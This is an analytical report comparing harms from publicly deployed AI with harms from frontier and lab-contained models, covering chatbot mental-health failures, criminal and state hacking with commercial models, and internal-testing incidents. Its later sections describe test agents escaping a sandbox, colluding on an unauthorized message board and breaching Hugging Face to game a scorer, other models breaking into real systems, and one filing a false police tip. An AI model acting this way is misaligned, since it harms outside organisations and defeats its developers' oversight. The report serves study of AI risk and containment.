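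OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, from which The Decoder calculated a figure of 1.2 million people a week.

This figure measures distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. The estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It does show how many people a bad answer could endanger.

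In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave an undesired response 9% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% does not apply to ordinary use. Multiplying it by the 1.2 million, which gives about 108,000 people a week, is therefore not a sound estimate of how many people receive undesired responses.

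The same tests help show whether a more capable model would have behaved better. OpenAI had clinicians compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. The improvement may come from greater capability, from the new training GPT-5 received for such conversations, or from both. Comparing two versions of GPT-5 comes closer to separating these causes.

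| Difficult test conversations about | Desired responses, earlier GPT-5 | Desired responses, October 2025 GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The earlier version was newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o, but it failed most of the tests about psychosis and mania. Between August and October, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these conversations, and the scores rose sharply within the same model generation. Targeted training therefore seems to have mattered more than general ability.

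These are the company's own tests, scored by its own software. If it picked conversations that earlier versions had handled badly, the improvement will look larger than it was. Expert judgments are uncertain too, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

More capable models may still help when a company uses them. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI's systems had already detected his distress but did not act on it, though a stronger model could perhaps have detected it sooner.

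### Failures that recur in harm to children

Jiao and colleagues looked for patterns in 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most of the reports came from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers assigned each incident the one failure most directly tied to the harm.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
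| Deployment, design and governance | 779 | 59% | Use in a setting where it breaks expectations about safety or age (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Errors by the model | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, illustrates the largest group. In 2023, Snap added it to an app with many young users, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers blame the setting more than the model, since the same answers might have been acceptable for adults. Another 146 incidents involved either users who relied too heavily on a system or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human, and the researchers put Setzer's death in this category. Invented facts, the best-known fault of language models, accounted for 47 incidents.

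Sexualization and sexual exploitation were the main harm in 447 incidents, a third of the total. The most common failure in these cases was again use in an unsuitable setting (138), ahead of malicious use (100) and breaches of rules or regulations (78). Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls aimed only at misuse would miss most of this abuse.

That conclusion is less certain than it appears from the numbers. Before the two researchers settled their differences, their agreement on failures was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. They disagreed most about categories that are hard to tell apart, including whether a system had broken expectations for its setting or an actual rule. The study also probably undercounts slow harms, such as growing dependence, because it relies on news reports.

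The results are good evidence that fixing model errors would leave most of these harms in place. They are weaker evidence about whether capability contributed, because the researchers coded only what had failed. A chatbot that holds a child's attention for months is working well in a technical sense, and the study has no category for a system that did harm because it was good at its task. Any contribution from fluency would therefore appear under design or misuse.

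### How weak were these systems?

Only some of the systems behind everyday harm were weak when the harm occurred, though people who contrast that harm with frontier risk often describe such systems as weak.

| System | Position at the time of the harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk-scoring model | Weaker | Single-purpose scoring tool |
| Autopilot | Weaker | Narrow system that needed constant supervision |
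| Tools used in fraud | Mostly unknown | Victims seldom learn which product the criminals used |
| Grok | Near the frontier as a chatbot | xAI's main product |
| Character.AI | Probably weaker | A conversational model built for entertainment |
| GPT-4o | Near the frontier | OpenAI's former flagship and still ChatGPT's default |

GPT-4o is the most important of these. OpenAI introduced it as its flagship in May 2024, eleven months before Adam Raine died. By April 2025, the company also sold reasoning models that were better at mathematics and programming, but GPT-4o was still among the best models available for conversation, the ability that mattered in this case. It looks weak only by the standards of late 2026.

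The deaths linked to GPT-4o therefore concern a widely deployed model that was at or very near the frontier. They are evidence that public access can be dangerous, but not that low capability is dangerous.

### Scale and design, or fluency?

One explanation for these harms is that companies designed ordinary systems badly and released them to enormous numbers of people. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes this argument, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Even rare failures matter at a large scale. With 800 million weekly users, a failure that occurs for one user in a million each week would affect 800 people.

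The opposing view is that design alone could not have led people to depend on chatbots. No one spent hundreds of hours confiding in the customer-service bots of 2015, because their answers were too poor. A vulnerable person will come to depend on a chatbot only if it can follow a long conversation, respond to emotion and sound as if it understands. Companies gave chatbots these capabilities by building better models.

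This reply is right that fluency is needed, but the level required seems to be well below that of frontier models. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot reportedly ran on a version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021 that was far behind the leading models of the time. Character.AI probably did not need a leading model either.

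The evidence fits a capability threshold better than a steady rise in danger as models improve. Chatbots had to reach a certain level of fluency before they could do this kind of harm, but beyond that level the outcome depended mostly on how many people used them, how companies trained them to respond to distress, and whether anything interrupted a dangerous conversation. OpenAI's results for the two versions of GPT-5 support this, since the company greatly reduced the rate of bad answers without a new generation of models.

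Fraud seems to have followed a similar course. Once image, voice and language models were good enough to produce convincing fakes, the losses depended on distribution and on how easily victims could move money. Autopilot is different because its limited ability to detect obstacles was part of the danger.

If thresholds of this kind are common, past harm from public systems is a poor guide to the risk from abilities the public has only just gained. GPT-J came out in 2021, and the Belgian case became public almost two years later. Someone counting chatbot-related suicides in 2021 would have found few or none, although anyone could already download a model fluent enough to be dangerous.

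## Which models attackers have used

Hacking is a good test of whether attackers need frontier models, because the leading developers watch for it and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's small, medium and large classes of model. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos classes, in which someone was copying a model's abilities.

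Some of these cases may not be examples of harm from weaker models. Opus was the strongest class the public could buy until Fable 5 went on sale in June, so an intrusion run on the newest Opus in January would belong in the frontier row, while one run on Haiku in August would belong in the weaker row. Anthropic names the three classes for the hacking cases as a group, so outsiders cannot tell which class was used in each case.

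### Espionage and extortion with Claude

One operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defense bodies and makers of military drones. Anthropic attributes it to a group whose activity matches Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers took email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government agency.

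CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organizations. Anthropic's count includes organizations the hackers only scouted or listed in their plans, so the number of break-ins is probably smaller.

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates. These groups took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then collected access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

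These results don't show how much Claude added to the damage. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so the amount of data stolen is weak evidence that Claude made the group more capable. The speed of the attacks is better evidence. In one case, the hackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic's other hacking cases involved smaller groups:

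| Operators | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organizations worldwide | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's working systems, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Hotel booking and financial technology firms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, for which they sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
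| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organizations | Access to at least 14 of them, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical of misuse. The cases show that people have done serious damage with models sold to the public, but not how often this happens.

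### The espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

The best-known case came a few months earlier, in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it traced to a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattacks and their methods.

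The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that only some of the attempted break-ins succeeded. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) lists government and critical infrastructure bodies in several countries among the victims. Anthropic banned the accounts and added defenses to detect similar attacks.

*Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Claude did up to 90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes Claude as needing human input at only a few key moments. The 90% figure measures how the hackers divided the labor, so it can't be used to determine whether the state-backed group would have failed without Claude, though the group would surely have needed more people or more time.

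Anthropic said the hackers used Claude Code but did not say which Claude model. In September 2025, Claude Code customers could use Opus 4.1, released that August, or Sonnet 4, released in May. Both were then among the strongest programming models, so the campaign belongs in the frontier row whichever one the hackers chose. Any paying customer in a supported country could use either model.

The campaign therefore involved neither a widely deployed weaker model nor a contained frontier model. Stronger safeguards or closer monitoring of a public product might have prevented it, but keeping unreleased models inside the laboratory would not have.

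Guru and colleagues think this campaign stood out because of the software the hackers built around Claude. The group used 30 of the methods in MITRE's catalogue. Dozens of less dangerous Claude users used at least as many, but this group connected its methods so that the model could carry out one stage after another. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, and free software now reproduces much of it. An attacker with a somewhat weaker model can therefore start from a better position than the Chinese group did in 2025.

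### What banned users did with Claude

A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's catalogue, rather than sampling at random, so the percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned.

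Anthropic reports that 560 of these people (67.3%) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The number of different methods they used varied little with skill, from an average of about 16 for the least skilled users to about 20 for the most skilled.

The study also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the use of Claude for work inside compromised networks grew and its use for phishing fell.

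The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware can therefore score highly without a known victim, so the rise doesn't measure successful attacks. Guru and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to find dangerous users before they caused harm. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

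Improvements in Claude may explain another part. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, and a model that contributes more to an attack raises the score even if the users are no more skilled or determined. This would fit the view that capability matters, but comparing two six-month periods cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of more ambitious users. The study ended just before Mythos Preview became available outside Anthropic, so it cannot show whether attackers would have chosen that model.

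### The search for intrusions with open-weight models

Anthropic can report only on Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also from September, covers misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' tools. Commercial models are prominent here too. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-linked group used Gemini at every stage of its attacks, an Iranian group used it and other tools to research targets, and North Korean hackers used AI to help steal cryptocurrency.

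In another case, criminals broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them to build and launch a mass credential-theft operation in less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that they eventually stole thousands of other parties' credentials. Google described their tool only as an AI coding chatbot, which isn't enough to place it in either row.

Open-weight models appear less often in these accounts. One case involves UNC6508, Google's name for a China-linked group that has spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. The group ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. This gave it free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial service would have. But the group must have broken in before it could run the model there, so the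 case does not show an open-weight model carrying out an intrusion.

A stronger example appeared in November 2026. Google's researchers found a server that Russian-speaking hackers had used to run what Google believes is the first cyberattack conducted by AI from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers seem to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server held data stolen from victims. Their system attacked flaws that software makers had just fixed, which is easier than finding unknown ones. As of September, Google had seen no fully automated attacks on real targets that used unknown flaws.

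The system used both frontier models and models that the hackers hosted themselves. The self-hosted models were almost certainly open-weight, because leading companies don't let customers download their closed models. The hackers therefore appear to have used open-weight models in real intrusions, but the case does not show that these models would have been enough without the frontier models.

Free hacking software is easy to confuse with open-weight models, but it usually directs a model rather than being one, and its users can often connect it to a commercial model. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such program, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others (Markovic 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Criminals' labels are also unreliable. One toolkit sold on the dark web as a purpose-built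 hacking AI ran on public models such as Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

### What developers can and cannot see

Developers get their best evidence from their own services. When someone uses Claude through Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can tell which model answered and can screen the requests and replies. This screening can expose an operation while its organizers are still preparing it. Anthropic cannot see what the same people do with another company's model, and it often relies on outside reports to learn what happened to the victims.

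The company can misidentify who is using an account, even on its own service. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely through access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. Attackers' own records are also imperfect evidence of which model they used, because attackers can be wrong about it. Anthropic found a reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude but were getting a different model.

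Google can see somewhat more because it also owns Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins at victims' organizations, whichever AI the attackers used. However, investigators who arrive after an attack may not be able to identify the model. In May 2026, Google described a tool that someone had built with AI assistance to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google's researchers said Gemini was not involved. A company can rule out its own model by checking its records, but it lacks the records to do the same for other models.

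When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's developer has no record of the requests, cannot close an account and may never learn of the attack. Investigators usually have to find traces in the victim's systems or get into the attacker's machine. Google learned about the Russian-speaking hackers' self-hosted models because the hackers had left their server exposed.

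Hackers who want to stay hidden therefore have a good reason to choose open-weight models, and the more careful they are, the less likely anyone is to record that choice. The published cases probably understate how many attacks involve open-weight models, most of which are weaker than frontier models. Nobody can tell from these reports how large the undercount is.

### Why the strongest models are missing

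Fable and Mythos do not appear in Anthropic's hacking cases. Attackers may have used other models because those were good enough, in which case restricting the strongest models prevents little hacking. It is also plausible that restricted access and safeguards kept attackers from using the strongest models. The restrictions would then be working, and attacks could get worse once similar abilities become available without them.

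The attacks support the first explanation. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on a completely new technique, and Google found that intrusions still exploit familiar weaknesses, only faster and on a larger scale. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report. Cost also matters, because an attacker who wants to try thousands of poorly defended companies may do better with a cheap, fast model than with the most capable one. The operators of a dating-app fraud in Anthropic's report chose models in this way, using Claude for long conversations and a small model from another company to suggest short replies.

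But attackers have also tried to get access to better models. The Russian-speaking criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. This is the most direct evidence that some criminals want restricted models and that access controls can stop them. However, it comes from only one group, which may have wanted to sell the access instead of using it.

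Prices on criminal markets suggest the same, though less clearly. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled during 2026. Criminals would have little reason to pay more for commercial models if free open-weight models met all their needs. However, a stolen account also provides computing power at someone else's expense and hides the attacker behind a real customer, so the higher prices may not reflect demand for greater capability.

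Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos, which explains its absence. Fable's absence is more informative because the public could buy it. Anthropic attributes the absence to safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, so it was available for at most 12 of the roughly 39 weeks that Anthropic's report covers, minus the time during which the government had temporarily removed it. Attackers may have had too little time to switch to it, and Anthropic may have had too little time to catch those who did.

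Anthropic's handling of suspicious requests could also hide attempts to misuse Fable. In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2 passes flagged requests to an older Opus model. If Fable 5 did the same during the summer, some attackers may have chosen Fable and received answers from Opus. An investigator who recorded only the model that answered would count these cases as misuse of Opus, even though the attackers had tried to use the stronger model and the safeguard had worked as intended.

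The explanations probably apply to different attackers. The ShinyHunters affiliates looked for any company with exposed credentials, and ordinary public models were good enough for that. Groups that need to find unknown flaws or get into well-defended systems have more to gain from a stronger model. The Chinese spies used one of the best models they could get in 2025, and the extortionists tried to get an even better one in 2026. The absence of Fable and Mythos from the hacking cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers have no use for them.

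## Harm from models kept inside the laboratories

Developers can also cause harm with their models before anyone else has access to them. They run thousands of copies of a model in training and testing, often with safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models they were testing had hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

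### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. The models worked on them as agents, with each copy running commands on a computer without a person directing it. Some of the agents got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face.

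OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the hacking to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with weaker safeguards than customers get. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt was one of the outside reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. The reviewers found about 1,200 agents helping one another through an unauthorized message board, and 700 of these agents joined the attack.

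The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached any released software.

The agents took much less from Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which identifies five customer datasets that the agents accessed. All five appeared to be related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The agents also read some technical records of searches. Network restrictions kept them out of the main production database, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models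 and datasets it offers to the public.

The OECD's monitor classifies the breach as an incident with actual harm, but the AI-generated summary in its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* wrongly states that no customer data was stolen. OpenAI found that an agent had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. They also attacked OpenAI itself. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

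Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company but that it did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, though no law required it to.

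Safeguards on public models slowed the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but they blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a widely available open-weight model, on its own computers, and this helped limit the damage from the contained model.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any exercise within four hours of setting up their message board. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that came from cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of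 the scorer did not actually check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI and had good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, including around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. However, three people spent only six days in total at the company, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of the safeguards and the company's plans to fix them. The public account of the damage therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. That account is more credible because Hugging Face had its own records and little reason to minimize OpenAI's part.

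OpenAI traced the behavior partly to training. In some training exercises, models had earned rewards after cheating or probing systems they had no reason to touch, and the cheating and probing became more common as training went on. Difficult exercises made the behavior worse. The 898 ExploitGym exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

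Some agents read about the attack, described it in their reasoning as unethical and left. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

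The test also ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team over a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) as of security.

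### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the internal model and, by July 25, had stopped training it and the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and has access to tools during training or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training its models to stop when a task is impossible.

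These measures closely match the failures of July, but METR and Redwood did not assess them. By October, OpenAI was also delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns among its researchers, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the breach.

### Other cases from internal use

The breach prompted developers to search their own records, and most of the other known cases emerged afterward. Outsiders found some of them. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported attempts to hack government websites in the United States and Canada.

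| Date in 2026 | Model | Event | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Posted details of a security exploit on public websites | No known misuse of the details |
| From April, disclosed July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Broke into real systems during security tests | Intrusions at three organizations |
| May 28 and June 9 | Unidentified agents, possibly OpenAI's | Tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | None |
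| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website | No investigation followed |
| Disclosed by October 10 | OpenAI models | Read public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways | None |
| Disclosed by October 10 | Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI | Tried to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office | None |

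Mythos did less without instruction than some accounts suggest. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to escape its test environment and email a researcher, but not to publish how it had done so, which it also did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned the model had gained unauthorized access when it emailed the researcher, who was having lunch in a park.

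The three break-ins by Claude models began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one case, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. Opus 4.7 could not find the fictional target, so it broke into the real website. The models needed only basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

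Anthropic found these break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, Android Authority reports. That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate must be higher among runs that had internet access. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, from tests the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

The evidence on government websites is weaker. OpenAI confirmed only that its models had used public information from the two American agencies, and it found no sign of a break-in. Transluce reported the attempted attacks, and it thought the agents that targeted the Education Department came from OpenAI. It said it could "not confidently attribute" the Canadian attempts to the company, although the tactics resembled earlier activity it had linked to OpenAI. OpenAI is reviewing the Canadian findings, and Canada's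 government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

The Philadelphia case involved a much weaker model. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

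The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, but the department called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In its report on the incident, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped first (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behavior.

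This use of Haiku 4.5 was internal, but the model was not contained, because Anthropic also sells it to the public. It was also well behind the frontier by July 2026. The case shows that a developer's private testing can affect outsiders even when the model is small and the action is as simple as filling in a form.

### An outage from fixing flaws that AI had found

AI can also cause harm indirectly, through people's efforts to protect themselves from it. The director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA) to the patching of flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Organizations are hurrying to fix such flaws before attackers can use them, and a rushed fix can break a working system.

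Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages that week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Officials have linked only the NSA's outage to AI.

Even that outage is hard to attribute to contained models, because models sold to the public can find software flaws too. Unlike in the other cases, the AI was also doing useful work. The flaws already existed, and leaving them unfixed might have done more harm than the outage. Still, the OECD's definition covers indirect harm, so a tally of the harm from powerful models so far should include the outage, with a note about its cause.

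### Powerful models or poor security?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, sees the Hugging Face breach as a warning about stronger models. He asks what developers should expect from much more powerful models if they cannot contain one at this level. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, puts more of the blame on engineering. She told Booth that the isolated environments developers use are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear power plants, which operators often disconnect from the internet.

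Much of the evidence supports Khlaaf. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks and left its usual monitoring off. People had connected Anthropic's models to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape. Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of control in 1988. The worm had no intelligence, so an escaped experiment can do damage without a powerful model.

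The agents' own ability also helped them get out. They found and combined several previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. A weaker model would probably have stayed inside. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a middle view. It argues that the methods were familiar to any security specialist, and that the new element was an agent linking them from start to finish without supervision. It also advises skepticism toward a company that describes its own product as dangerously powerful.

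GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share of the activity does not show that public models were incapable of such an attack, because that share depends partly on how many agents were running each model. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the main exploits against Hugging Face, although only after another agent had worked it out. Since the two models were of similar scale, the internal model's training in persistence and teamwork may have mattered as much as its raw ability.

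The two explanations are compatible, because a more capable model needs stronger containment. Physically disconnecting the test computers would probably have prevented the breach, even with this model. Escaping from an environment with ordinary security seems to require a strong model, but once a model has internet access, even Haiku 4.5 can cause trouble.

METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic also suggests that capability matters. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

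METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, so the conclusion about July 2026 may not hold for the stronger models Anthropic released in November.

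### How serious the harm has been

None of these cases is known to have injured anyone, and none caused losses close to those from fraud with public AI tools. The Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Claude models were real intrusions, so they count as incidents, while the failed attempts on government websites were only hazards. The Hugging Face breach is the most serious. In late July, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity by its models on that scale.

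Besides having files stolen, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and pay for an investigation. About a third of its infrastructure needed rebuilding, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*, though Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions only the compromised machines.

Hugging Face's defenses helped limit the damage by protecting its main database, and its staff eventually removed the intruders. But the agents had administrator-level access to parts of its systems and used it mostly to look for information about a test. Someone with the same access who wanted to destroy data or extort money could have done far more harm.

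## Correcting for use, reporting and severity

Databases hold thousands of incidents involving public AI systems and only a handful involving contained models. These counts cannot show which kind is more dangerous, because public systems have far more users and outsiders can see much more of what goes wrong with them. A count also gives a $200 fraud the same weight as a $26 million one. A fairer comparison starts from an identity:

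expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use that could produce harm, measured in users, conversations or agent runs. Multiplying it by the incident rate (incidents per unit of exposure) gives the expected number of incidents, and multiplying that by the average harm per incident gives the expected total. The number of incidents in a database is a different product:

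recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share reported

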